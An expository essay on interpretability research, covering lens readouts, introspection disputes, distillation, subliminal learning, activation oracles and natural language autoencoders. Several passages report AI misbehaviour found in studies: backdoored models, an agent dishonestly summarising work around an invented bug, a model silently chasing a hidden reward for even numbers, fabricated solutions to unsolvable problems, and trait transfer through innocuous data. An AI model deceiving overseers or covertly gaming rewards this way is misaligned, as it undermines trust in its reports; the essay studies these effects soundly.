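| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The model still detected a French sentence in the last passage. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, including the two that the swap didn't affect. A word's appearance in the readout therefore doesn't show that the current task depends on it.

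The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each point in the text, they removed the ten most active lens directions from a band of layers, but spared any word the model was about to output. With the widest band, performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The model could still judge whether a review was positive, recognise ungrammatical sentences, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It did much worse at analogies, summaries, translation, simple ciphers and sonnets, falling well below an intact smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school maths problems fell less if it could write out its working, presumably because it could read back the intermediate results.

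Gurnee and colleagues call the surviving tasks "automatic". These included multiple-choice questions about facts, but not trivia questions that needed a free-form answer. The researchers suggest that a network uses the J-space when it has to pass a result to whatever process the present task requires, and that it can do without the J-space when the same process always uses the result. They don't know how general this rule is and can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

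### What the lens can miss

The lens has directions only for the words and pieces of words in the model's vocabulary. A prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Concepts with no short name may not appear at all. This makes failures hard to interpret. For example, swaps of number words often failed, perhaps because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or because the directions it uses for numbers don't match the number words.

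The readout also leaves out relations between concepts, which seriously limits its use in finding a world model. If the trained agent in the six-room building were a language model, a readout of "odd", "room" and "left" would show that these concepts were active, but not that the odd rooms are on the left. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the model combines concepts into relations in ways the lens can't detect. They also can't make sense of some readouts.

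Neel Nanda, who also worked on Othello-GPT, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. His replication appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of commentary that Anthropic invited.

The researchers took the idea of a "global workspace" from neuroscience. In this theory, specialised processes in the brain work separately and without awareness, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once, including those that produce speech. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the J-space with the version of the theory they helped develop. They consider the parallels close but also list differences. The brain sustains a thought through loops of activity, whereas a language model processes each word in one pass through its layers.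 The J-space holds about 25 active words, while human working memory is usually thought to have three or four slots. But several of the 25 words may belong to one idea, and when the model read lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time.

One experiment separates using a concept from naming it. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. The researchers told it either to name the country or to name a different one. After they removed "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space, the model could still name the country when asked, but when told to name a different one, it said "France" about five times as often as before. The model apparently needs the early representation to avoid giving that answer.

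Dehaene and Naccache also cite the addition case as a sign that the J-space gives a model limited access to its own workings, though they say the evidence is still thin. They believe that consciousness consists of sharing information in this way. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and the experiments on reports don't depend on the answer.

### Correct reports of learned structure

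In the addition case, training did not require the model to learn an accurate description of its method. Yet in some experiments, models have correctly described things they learned in training, even though no training text stated them.

In an early example, *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, identified by a code number. Someone with a map could find the city by drawing circles around three of the known cities and seeing where they cross. But each distance was in a separate training example, so the clues never appeared together. After training, the model could say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it. The researchers also found such inferences unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated structures.

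This is a favourable case for self-report, because the model already had the concept of Paris and a word for it. Training only had to link the code number to that concept.

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues studied dispositions instead. They trained models to make risky economic choices, using training text that never described the choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Models trained to write insecure code likewise reported that their code was insecure. Models with a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, could sometimes report that they had one, but by default they couldn't state the trigger.

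In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between options such as two flats, using randomly generated weights for features such as natural light and quiet. When asked for the weights, the models gave numbers with some accuracy, and further training made these reports more accurate. Imitating human explanations can't account for this, because human writing wouldn't reveal weights picked at random.

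But an accurate report may not come from the process it describes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model may draw on stored knowledge about itself rather than monitor its decisions as it makes them, a possibility Plunkett and colleagues themselves note. Training on thousands of choices could produce both a rule for choosing flats and a separate belief about that rule. The two would agree at first, but might not if the rule later changed. Researchers could test for this by altering the activations that represent how much weight the model gives to quiet, then seeing whether its choices and its report change together.

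Training can also change what a model does by changing what it would report. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that applied to the situation. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 cases in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to summarise its progress. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed 176 lens directions related to ethics and reflection, dishonesty rose back to 0.22. Suppression had less effect in a second test of deception, so some of the improvement there must have come from something else.

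### The dispute over introspection

Researchers disagree about whether any such report counts as *introspection*. Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the model must have *privileged access*, meaning that its report depends on its internal state in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. Second, the model must represent something about its own representations, for example that it reached an answer by guessing, and not just the subject of the question.

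Singh and colleagues found that one well-known kind of test fails the first condition. In that test, Li Ji-An and colleagues had shown a language model example sentences with labels computed from its own activations, and the model learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input words, before the network had processed them in context, and these predicted the labels as well as the model or better. When they defined labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label.

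In another test, the classifiers had to predict how strongly a model would favour its own knowledge over a false claim in the prompt. Their only input was two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with nothing to indicate that the prompt contained a false claim. They still matched or beat the models' published results.

Experiments with "injected thoughts" meet the first condition, because the researchers add a concept directly to the activations. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude models could sometimes tell that this had happened. Singh and colleagues asked whether the models detect the injection or only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but they did not change its activations.

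Two models with public weights, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original test, but they also reported an injection in many of the new trials. When the researchers gave them a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, which might have done better.

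Gurnee and colleagues' own injection experiment avoids part of this objection, since it tests whether the model can name the concept rather than whether it notices an injection. They added the direction for "lightning" while the model read the question, then started its reply for it with a claim to have detected a thought. The model named lightning, although the word appeared nowhere in the text. It didn't mention lightning earlier in its reply, so the injection hadn't just made it repeat the word. But the result doesn't meet the second condition, because a network that names whichever concept is most active would give the same answer without representing anything about its own state.

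The second condition may not matter much to someone who wants to know what a model has learned. A fuel gauge is useful because its needle depends on the level in the tank, even though the gauge doesn't represent itself. A report about a world model is useful in the same way if it changes when the world model changes. Introspection in Singh and colleagues' sense would matter more if we relied on a model to detect its own errors.

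### Knowing that a problem has no solution

A model may hold information in a reportable format and still not report it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then made it begin a new answer with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, yet the model went on to argue for the rejected option in 88% of cases.

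Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, looked for a similar gap in mathematics. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. Models often fabricate solutions to unsolvable problems like these. They trained one linear probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would say so.

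They compared the probes' directions by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Across seven models, the cosine ranged from 0.255 to 0.647, or angles of about 75 to 50 degrees, so the directions are different but clearly related. Some of the difference could come from noise, since two probes for the same thing rarely end up with identical weights.

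On unsolvable problems, the probe for what the model would say differed more between honest and fabricated answers than the probe for solvability did. Hints also affected the first probe more in Gemma-4-31B. A strong hint that a problem might have no solution changed the first probe's output but not the solvability probe's in 55.2% of cases, while the reverse happened in only 8.4%. With a milder hint, Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no difference between the two probes.

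Xiros and colleagues conclude that fabrication mainly reflects a change in what a model says rather than in what it knows. But they trained the "knowledge" probe on whether each problem was actually solvable. Its success shows that the activations contain evidence of solvability, but not that the model has reached a conclusion about it. The probe might partly rely on traces that the editing left in the problems. It also did worse than the other probe in every model, so its smaller changes are harder to interpret.

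### Results and workings

In the addition case, the model's description of its method didn't depend on the two routes it used. A shortage of words can't be the reason, since anyone can describe the routes in a few sentences. If someone disabled the route for the last digit, the model would presumably get sums wrong but still give the same description of carrying the 1.

A longer calculation gives a clue to what is missing. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout showed 21, then 42, then 49, at successively later layers. The network needed 21 and 42 for later steps. The readout didn't show how the network had added 4 and 17, and no later step used that information.

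Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion about when a network uses the J-space would explain the difference. A result that many different steps might need benefits from a common format, and in a language model that format is closely tied to words. The workings inside a step have only one use, so they don't need that format. The length of a line falls between the two, because the network normally uses it only to place a line break but can move the number into the J-space when a question requires it.

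Whether structure is implicit can therefore depend on what the model is doing. An honest answer doesn't show that the model held the information in a reportable form a moment earlier, while acting on it. To show that a report comes from the structure it describes, researchers have to change the structure and check that the report changes too. They have done this for single concepts such as "Spanish" and "soccer", but a description of a whole building or street map would also have to get the relations between places right.

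## Ways to pass on a learned model

Suppose the trained agent in the six-room building has one middle layer with 16 activations. Its input is a row of 13 digits, seven for its position and six for its goal, and its output is one score each for "left", "right" and "forward". It then has 275 weights, including the constant it adds to each sum. An engineer can save these in a text file and share it. Another agent with the same design can load the file and find every room immediately, so the file transfers everything the trained agent has learned. But a person who opens the file sees 275 decimals and can't tell which door leads to room 5.

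The file is a message made of symbols, and a string in Collins's sense, but loading it isn't transfer by symbols because the newcomer doesn't interpret it. Loading the file replaces the newcomer's weights, and with them anything it had learned about other buildings. A newcomer that reads "odd rooms left, even rooms right" keeps what it had learned, and can compare the sentence with its experience and ignore it if the two disagree.

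A person could also use the file without loading it into a network. With a page of instructions, they could work out the agent's move for any place and goal in 48 multiplications and some additions. This seems to meet the definition of transfer by symbols, because the person already knows how to multiply and needs no retraining. But they would only be running the agent by hand. To learn which rooms are on the left, they would have to work through the same six questions that the outsider put to the agent.

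A recipient needs only arithmetic to run the file. To use a message as a model of the building, the recipient needs concepts of rooms and doors and has to be able to match parts of the message with them. This is possible with the card and the door list but not with the file.

### Copying weights

Copying the weights is exact and takes seconds, but both networks need the same layers, the same way of encoding rooms and goals, and the same order of weights. The order matters because a single weight has no meaning apart from its place among the others. If we swap two of the trained agent's 16 middle activations, along with all the weights that lead into and out of them, the agent behaves exactly as before. The 16 can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, and each order gives a different file for the same agent.

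An engineer usually can't copy one piece of knowledge into a network that someone trained separately, because the other network may use different activations for the same job. Networks with a common starting point are an exception. In 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues trained copies of a network further on different tasks and subtracted the original weights from each result. They could then give the original network several skills at once by adding several of these differences to its weights.

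### Distillation

In distillation, engineers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. They run the teacher on many inputs, record the probability it gives each possible answer, and adjust the student's weights until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. The student can have a different design, as long as it takes the same kind of input and gives the same kind of output.

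The teacher's probabilities contain more information than its answers. Suppose a network that classifies handwritten digits is given a 2 and assigns a score of 10 to "2", 6 to "3" and 1 to "7". The usual formula turns these scores into probabilities of 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.01%. Dividing the scores by 4 first gives 68%, 25% and 7%, and the student can then easily learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

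Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used this method in 2015. Their teacher network made 67 errors on 10,000 test digits. A smaller student network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it learned from the teacher's softened probabilities. They then repeated the training without any images of 3s, so the student could learn about 3s only from the teacher's probabilities for other digits. The student answered "3" too rarely, but after they corrected the one constant responsible, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

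A student model copies its teacher's answers but may compute them differently. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations doesn't search, although Stockfish does. If we trained a student on the agent's 42 answers, it could learn 42 separate mechanisms, even if the agent had a single component for odd-numbered goals. The student also couldn't state the layout any better than the agent can.

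### Lists of numbers and a love of owls

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a teacher model's traits from seemingly unrelated data, which they called *subliminal learning*. In the set-up described by *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune (further train) a student on these lists. The lists never mention cats, yet the student sometimes starts to name the cat as its favourite animal. In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, training on lists from an owl-loving teacher raised how often the student chose owls from 12% to about 60%.

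The lists of numbers passed on the teacher's preference for owls when the student was trained on them, but not when Cloud and colleagues put them in the student's prompt. Training on the lists also generally failed to pass on the preference when teacher and student came from different base models.

Both findings make sense if the trait passes through shared weights, since each weight affects many outputs. Suppose raising one weight increases a network's preference for owls and also slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student that starts from the same weights can match the teacher's numbers by raising that weight, which also increases its preference for owls. A student with different weights has to make other adjustments to match the same numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this. If the teacher differs from the student only by a small training step, then a small enough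 step towards any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student further from the teacher.

It is less clear how common the effect is in language models. Researchers have found it in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. It also notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the results on GPT models hard to examine. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Cloud and colleagues also passed the ability to read digits from one small image network to another without LoRA, by training the student on the teacher's responses to random noise.

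### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can't load a network's weights into their brains, so they have to learn from it in another way. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters through examples.

They started with positions in which AlphaZero's search had compared several lines of play. For each concept, they looked for a direction in the network's activations that was stronger along the line AlphaZero chose than along the lines it rejected. They then discarded directions that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games did, since these probably represented familiar ideas.

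Before involving people, the researchers tested each remaining concept on another network. They collected positions in which the concept was especially strong and used some of them to train an early version of AlphaZero that didn't yet choose the right moves. If this network then did better on other positions for the same concept, the concept could at least be taught to a machine.

The grandmasters first tried to solve such positions without help. They then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that humans lack but are able to grasp.

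With four players, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from getting used to positions of this type. The players also saw moves rather than a definition, so each may have formed a different idea of what the positions had in common. A grandmaster can read a single printed position, but the players had to learn from a series of them, as trainee chick sexers learn from a series of chicks. The method also relies on what the players already know, so a beginner would probably learn very little from the same diagrams.

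### Inventing a word

People may struggle to state a concept a network has learned because they have no word for it. In 2025, John Hewitt and colleagues proposed that people and language models should share new words for such concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues add a made-up word to a language model's vocabulary, represented by a new row of numbers. They adjust only that row, leaving the model's other weights fixed, until requests that contain the word produce responses that show the intended concept. Their first words controlled how long a response was and how much repeated responses varied. People already have words for both, so these experiments show that the method works, but not that it can capture a concept people lack.

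In later work, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to define the new words. They tested each definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the word, and some definitions had the same effect. They also found "machine-only synonyms", existing words that a human reader would consider unrelated but that affect the model in a similar way, so a definition that works for the model can mislead a person.

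A new word lets people ask for a concept before they understand it, but they still have to study the model's responses to learn what the word means. Another model can't use the word's row of numbers, because its table and weights are different. A word for one concept also leaves out how that concept relates to others, and a map of a building consists mostly of such relations.

### Fitting an equation to a network

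Equations are best at expressing relations between quantities. *Symbolic regression* searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Suppose a network has learned how strongly two bodies attract each other, and it predicts forces of 12.1, 2.9, 1.4 and 0.74 at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The formula 12/r, where r is the distance, gives 12, 6, 4 and 3, which fits badly. The formula 12/r² gives 12, 3, 1.33 and 0.75, which is close. A longer formula could match all four predictions exactly, but it would also copy the network's errors, so the search program favours short formulas.

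In 2020, Miles Cranmer and colleagues used this approach on networks that had learned to predict the motion of simulated particles. These networks compute a few numbers for each pair of particles, add them up, and use the sum to predict how a particle will move. The researchers trained the networks to use as few numbers as possible. The remaining numbers closely tracked the true forces, and symbolic regression recovered the force laws from them. The researchers then applied the method to a simulation of dark matter and found a new formula for its density. The formula made better predictions than the network it came from on kinds of data missing from the training set.

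Two years later, Pablo Lemos, Cranmer and colleagues trained a similar network on 30 years of data on the motion of the Sun, planets and large moons. The network had to learn the masses of these bodies as well as the forces between them. Symbolic regression then produced Newton's law of gravity.

The orbit network that Vafa and colleagues tested did not yield this law. One difference is that Lemos and colleagues built much of the physics into their network. It computed a separate force for each pair of bodies, obeyed Newton's second and third laws of motion, and treated all directions in space alike. Lemos's team knew which part of the network to fit a formula to and which quantities the formula should contain. A network with no separate component for the force could predict the same orbits by a method that no short formula matches.

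Cranmer later released PySR, a free program for symbolic regression, and newer systems use language models to suggest formulas. Finding the right formula is still hard when a model can't recite a famous equation. On LLM-SRBench, a 2025 test designed to prevent such recitation, the best system at the time found the right formula in 31.5% of cases. These systems usually fit formulas directly to data, so the formulas don't necessarily describe what a network has learned.

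### Writing a program

Most environments can't be described by one short equation. Describing the six-room building takes a list of separate facts, and a card game has dozens of rules with exceptions. A program can express these facts and rules, and a person who knows the programming language can read it.

In 2025, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write games as Python programs. They gave it each game's rules in ordinary English, along with records of some games. The program had to list the legal moves, compute the next state after each move, and recognise the end of the game. The researchers ran it on the recorded games and sent any mismatches back to the model, which corrected its code. A standard search algorithm then used the finished program to plan.

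The tests covered ten games, four of them invented for the study so that the model couldn't already know them. In nine of the ten, the resulting player did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model at the time, which chose its moves directly. Language models used this way often make illegal moves, which searching through a correct program prevents.

Written rules aren't always available. In the same year, Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues introduced PoE-World, which learns Atari games from short demonstrations instead. A language model writes many small programs, each describing one regularity in the game, and the system learns how much to rely on each program.

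A program like this is an explicit transition model. An agent can run it, and a person can read it or change one rule without touching the others. But it can be wrong about situations that never came up in the recorded games. If no recorded walk used the door from room 4 to room 6, a program that leaves out that door still passes every test.

### Asking an oracle about activations

The most direct way to get symbols from a network would be to translate its activations into sentences. Researchers have trained language models to do this. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language.

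Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built each oracle from a copy of the model they wanted to read. The oracle's input contained a few placeholder characters followed by a question, such as whether a text is positive. Early in the oracle's calculation, they added the target model's activations at the placeholders, scaled to match the size of the activations already there. They trained each oracle on about a million examples with known answers. The examples included questions about instructions the target model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about the words just before or after a passage.

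They then tried the oracles on models fine-tuned afterwards. Twenty of these models had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Other models had learned facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food. The researchers gave these models only a name and asked the oracle about the person. The oracles for three models with public weights were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time.

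The fine-tuned models could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people, so most of what they had learned didn't reach the oracle's answers. This may be partly because the facts weren't firmly represented in the activations the researchers took. The oracles also often give wrong answers and don't indicate when an answer is uncertain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into the right words. A concept could therefore be in the activations even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

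### Whose knowledge is in the translation?

An oracle is a language model that has learned a lot about the world. If we give it activations from a model that has just read "the United States" and ask for the country's currency, it may only need to identify the country from the activations. It can then answer "the dollar" from what it has already learned.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on two methods that preceded activation oracles. On six sets of factual questions, a trained translator with access to a Llama model's activations averaged 64% correct, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw the original text but no activations. With a Ministral model, the copy without activations averaged 68% and the translator 61%. Good scores on these questions therefore don't show that the translator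 has read anything from the activations beyond the original text.

To separate the translator's knowledge from the target model's, Li and colleagues trained the target model on facts about invented people with invented attributes. The translators had not been trained on these facts, and they scored 0.00 on all six attributes. The researchers also tried the reverse, with a translator that had learned the facts and a target model that hadn't. A faithful translator should have scored zero, but the trained translator gave the invented facts in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers could be correct by chance, but the more natural explanation is that the translator reported its own knowledge.

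Karvonen and colleagues' results partly answer this objection. Their oracles also hadn't learned the facts about the invented people, so their improvement over untrained copies, though modest, likely comes from the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) advises researchers to choose test questions that an oracle should be able to answer but that are hard for a model that sees only the text, and to check this directly.

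The sender and the translator also need to be closely related. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral model to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 when Llama read its own activations.

### From activations to text and back

An oracle needs training questions with known answers. *Natural language autoencoders* avoid this by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. One, the verbalizer, turns a row of activations h into a few short pieces of text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to produce the original activations. Training reduces the squared distance between h and the reconstruction.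 The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean)

If always guessing the mean activations gives an error of 100 and the reconstructions give an error of 30, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The researchers first train both copies on summaries that another model wrote, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

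These descriptions can state relations, unlike the single words that researchers read from the J-space. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The verbalizer's text described even numbers as rewarded. The researchers changed this to "penalized", ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

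The researchers did something similar with a poem. After a line that ended in "grab it", the text suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". When they changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text and made related edits, the model usually ended the next line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some of the lines made little sense.

The descriptions also contain many false claims. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and checking any conclusion by another method.

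### A description that identifies but doesn't explain

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that rebuilding activations from an explanation is the wrong way to test it. Suppose a description reads "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the first half to find the right activations, in which case the second half could be false without affecting the score.

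Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how often specific claims affect the reconstructions of a publicly available autoencoder for a Qwen model. Replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative made the reconstruction worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because the test misses many claims that do matter. The reconstructions were good overall and remained so after paraphrasing, which suggests that they depended mostly on the general topic.

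In small artificial worlds where he knew every fact, Dingeto found that the two copies developed private codes in all five runs with standard training. The reconstructor relied on false wording, so the pair could, for instance, use "silver" for activations from a story about rope. When he swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions, reliance on the false words dropped from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still helped. Such a description looks like English, but as with the weights file, only a recipient trained to match the sender can use it.

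Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of private codes in their larger autoencoders. Shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. But the training objective doesn't require readable text, so whether the descriptions stay readable depends on how training starts and how long it continues.

Giving the descriptions to another reader provides stronger evidence that people could use them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost every phrasing of the questions, the model did better reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the text itself. Those activations apparently contained information that the model couldn't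 easily report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the advantage depends on the reader as well as the description.

In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the verbalizer's descriptions became more useful for identifying a book's period at first, then less useful as training continued, even though reconstructions of the activations kept improving. The verbalizer may have replaced information about the period with details that helped more with reconstruction.

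*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in the variance explained, so it doesn't always need retraining when the model changes. But the new model has to share most of the original's training history. A person reading the autoencoder's output needs only English and enough background to understand the claims.

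### The routes compared

| Route | What sender and recipient must share | What the recipient gets | What is lost or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | The same design and encoding | The complete network | The recipient's previous weights |
| Distillation | The same kinds of input and output | A new implicit model | The teacher's way of reaching its answers |
| Chosen examples | Expertise, such as years of chess | Better judgement in similar cases | A statement of the concept |
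| A new word | Access to the same language model | A way to ask for one concept | Its relations to other concepts |
| An equation | Quantities such as mass and distance | A short explicit model | Anything the formula doesn't fit |
| A program | A programming language | An explicit transition model | Rules missing from the description and the test cases |
| Sentences from activations | A language, and a translator closely related to the network | Claims about the network's state at one point | Many details, and which claims are true |

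Only equations, programs and sentences can pass on relations without training the recipient. Someone still has to extract the relations, and the difficult part, such as choosing which quantities an equation should include, usually happens before the recipient sees any symbols.

### Translating a model or replacing it

An explicit model can be useful without being a translation of the network's own model. When Lehrach and colleagues' programs outplay a language model that chooses its moves directly, they must be new models rather than exact translations of whatever the language model uses to play. We should judge them by whether they fit the game.

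We should judge a translation by whether it fits the network, including the network's mistakes. After the builders swap the doors to rooms 5 and 6, the trained agent still goes left to look for room 5. A faithful translation of its model would put room 5 on the left. A corrected door list would help a visitor more but would mislead an engineer about where the agent will go.

Matching the network's behaviour isn't enough to translate its model either. The rule on the card, "odd rooms left, even rooms right", predicts every choice the agent makes in the hall, before and after the swap, but it translates the agent's model only if the agent has a single component for odd-numbered goals.

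Šekrst and Geld use earlier work at Anthropic to show how an intervention can check a translation. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A table that linked Dallas directly to Austin would have given the right answer to the original question, but it wouldn't have predicted this change.

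By this standard, the equation for dark matter is partly a translation of the network and partly an improvement on it. Cranmer and colleagues fitted the equation to the network's internal numbers, but it predicted new kinds of data better than the network did, so the two must differ on that data. The transition models from P-learning need a similar check, because an accurate model extracted from an agent's values may contain structure that the agent never uses in that form.

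Individual claims from autoencoders have passed such checks, including those about the reward and the rhyme. If a description of the building puts room 3 before room 5, reversing that order in the activations should change the route the network plans.

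## Whether some learned structure has no human description

A faithful description of the six-room building takes only a few familiar concepts, such as room, door, left and odd. A network trained on proteins, or on much of the internet, may have learned structure that no familiar concept fits. Some researchers think that part of this structure has no human description at all. Their case has four steps:

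1. Capable networks act on structure that people have not described.
2. Some of this structure matches no human concept and has no short description.
3. Reading a representation means describing it in human concepts.
4. So some of what drives capable networks cannot be read.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained plays at grandmaster level, and nobody has written down what it learned about chess.

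Step 2 combines two claims, which correspond to two of the obstacles that stop people from passing on what they know. A structure may match no existing human concept but be easy to explain once someone supplies one, or it may involve only familiar concepts but take a million pages to describe. The argument also moves from what matches no concept today to what can *never* be read, so it needs a reason to think that people won't form the missing concepts later.

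### Smolensky's two processors

In 1988, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that human thinking uses two processors. The *conscious rule interpreter* follows instructions stated in language, as a beginner does with a recipe. The *intuitive processor* handles perception, skilled movement and most expert judgement. Smolensky argued that the intuitive processor works like a neural network and cannot be described completely and precisely in terms of concepts.

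Cheng (2026) explains in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that each unit's activation in such a processor depends on the activations of all the others. A single unit needn't stand for anything a person could name. Smolensky thought that concepts describe the result approximately, much as Newton's laws describe objects that obey quantum mechanics.

This supports only part of step 2. Smolensky allowed for an exact description in terms of units and equations, and an approximate description in concepts may be good enough for many purposes.

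### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Cheng makes a stronger claim, that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly those that no set of human-readable rules can capture. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose someone had fully explained a language model, which Cheng takes to mean that they had readable rules that gave its behaviour for every input. A program that followed these rules would be an *expert system*, the kind of program engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing experts and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so the rules can't exist.

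The history of expert systems shows that the rules people got from interviews were too weak, but not that rules nobody has written would be too. A file of weights, plus a page of instructions for multiplying them, is already a set of rules that reproduces a network exactly. Cheng could reply that nobody can understand billions of multiplications, but then the obstacle is the length of the rules, and the failure of expert systems proves nothing about that.

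Cheng also argues that tacit skills cannot be written down because their variables depend on each other continuously. In a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, a cook named Ding carves an ox with perfect ease. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on the depth of the blade, which depends on the force he used, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. However, the planets also affect each other continuously, and Newton's law of gravity fits on one line. Such a system can be easy to describe even when its behavior is hard to calculate.

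Cheng cites a theorem that gives better support for step 2. Under this theorem, any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. But the model might be making meaningless mistakes on those inputs, and an explanation that left out those mistakes could still cover everything we care about.

### Counting possible distinctions

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines a *xeno-representation* as a structure that a model uses but for which people have no adequate concept. The paper starts with a counting argument. Any distinction divides a network's possible internal states into two groups. If the network had infinitely many states, there would be more ways to divide them than there are finite descriptions, so some distinctions would have no finite description. Real networks have finitely many states, so every distinction has a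 description, but most of these descriptions are extremely long.

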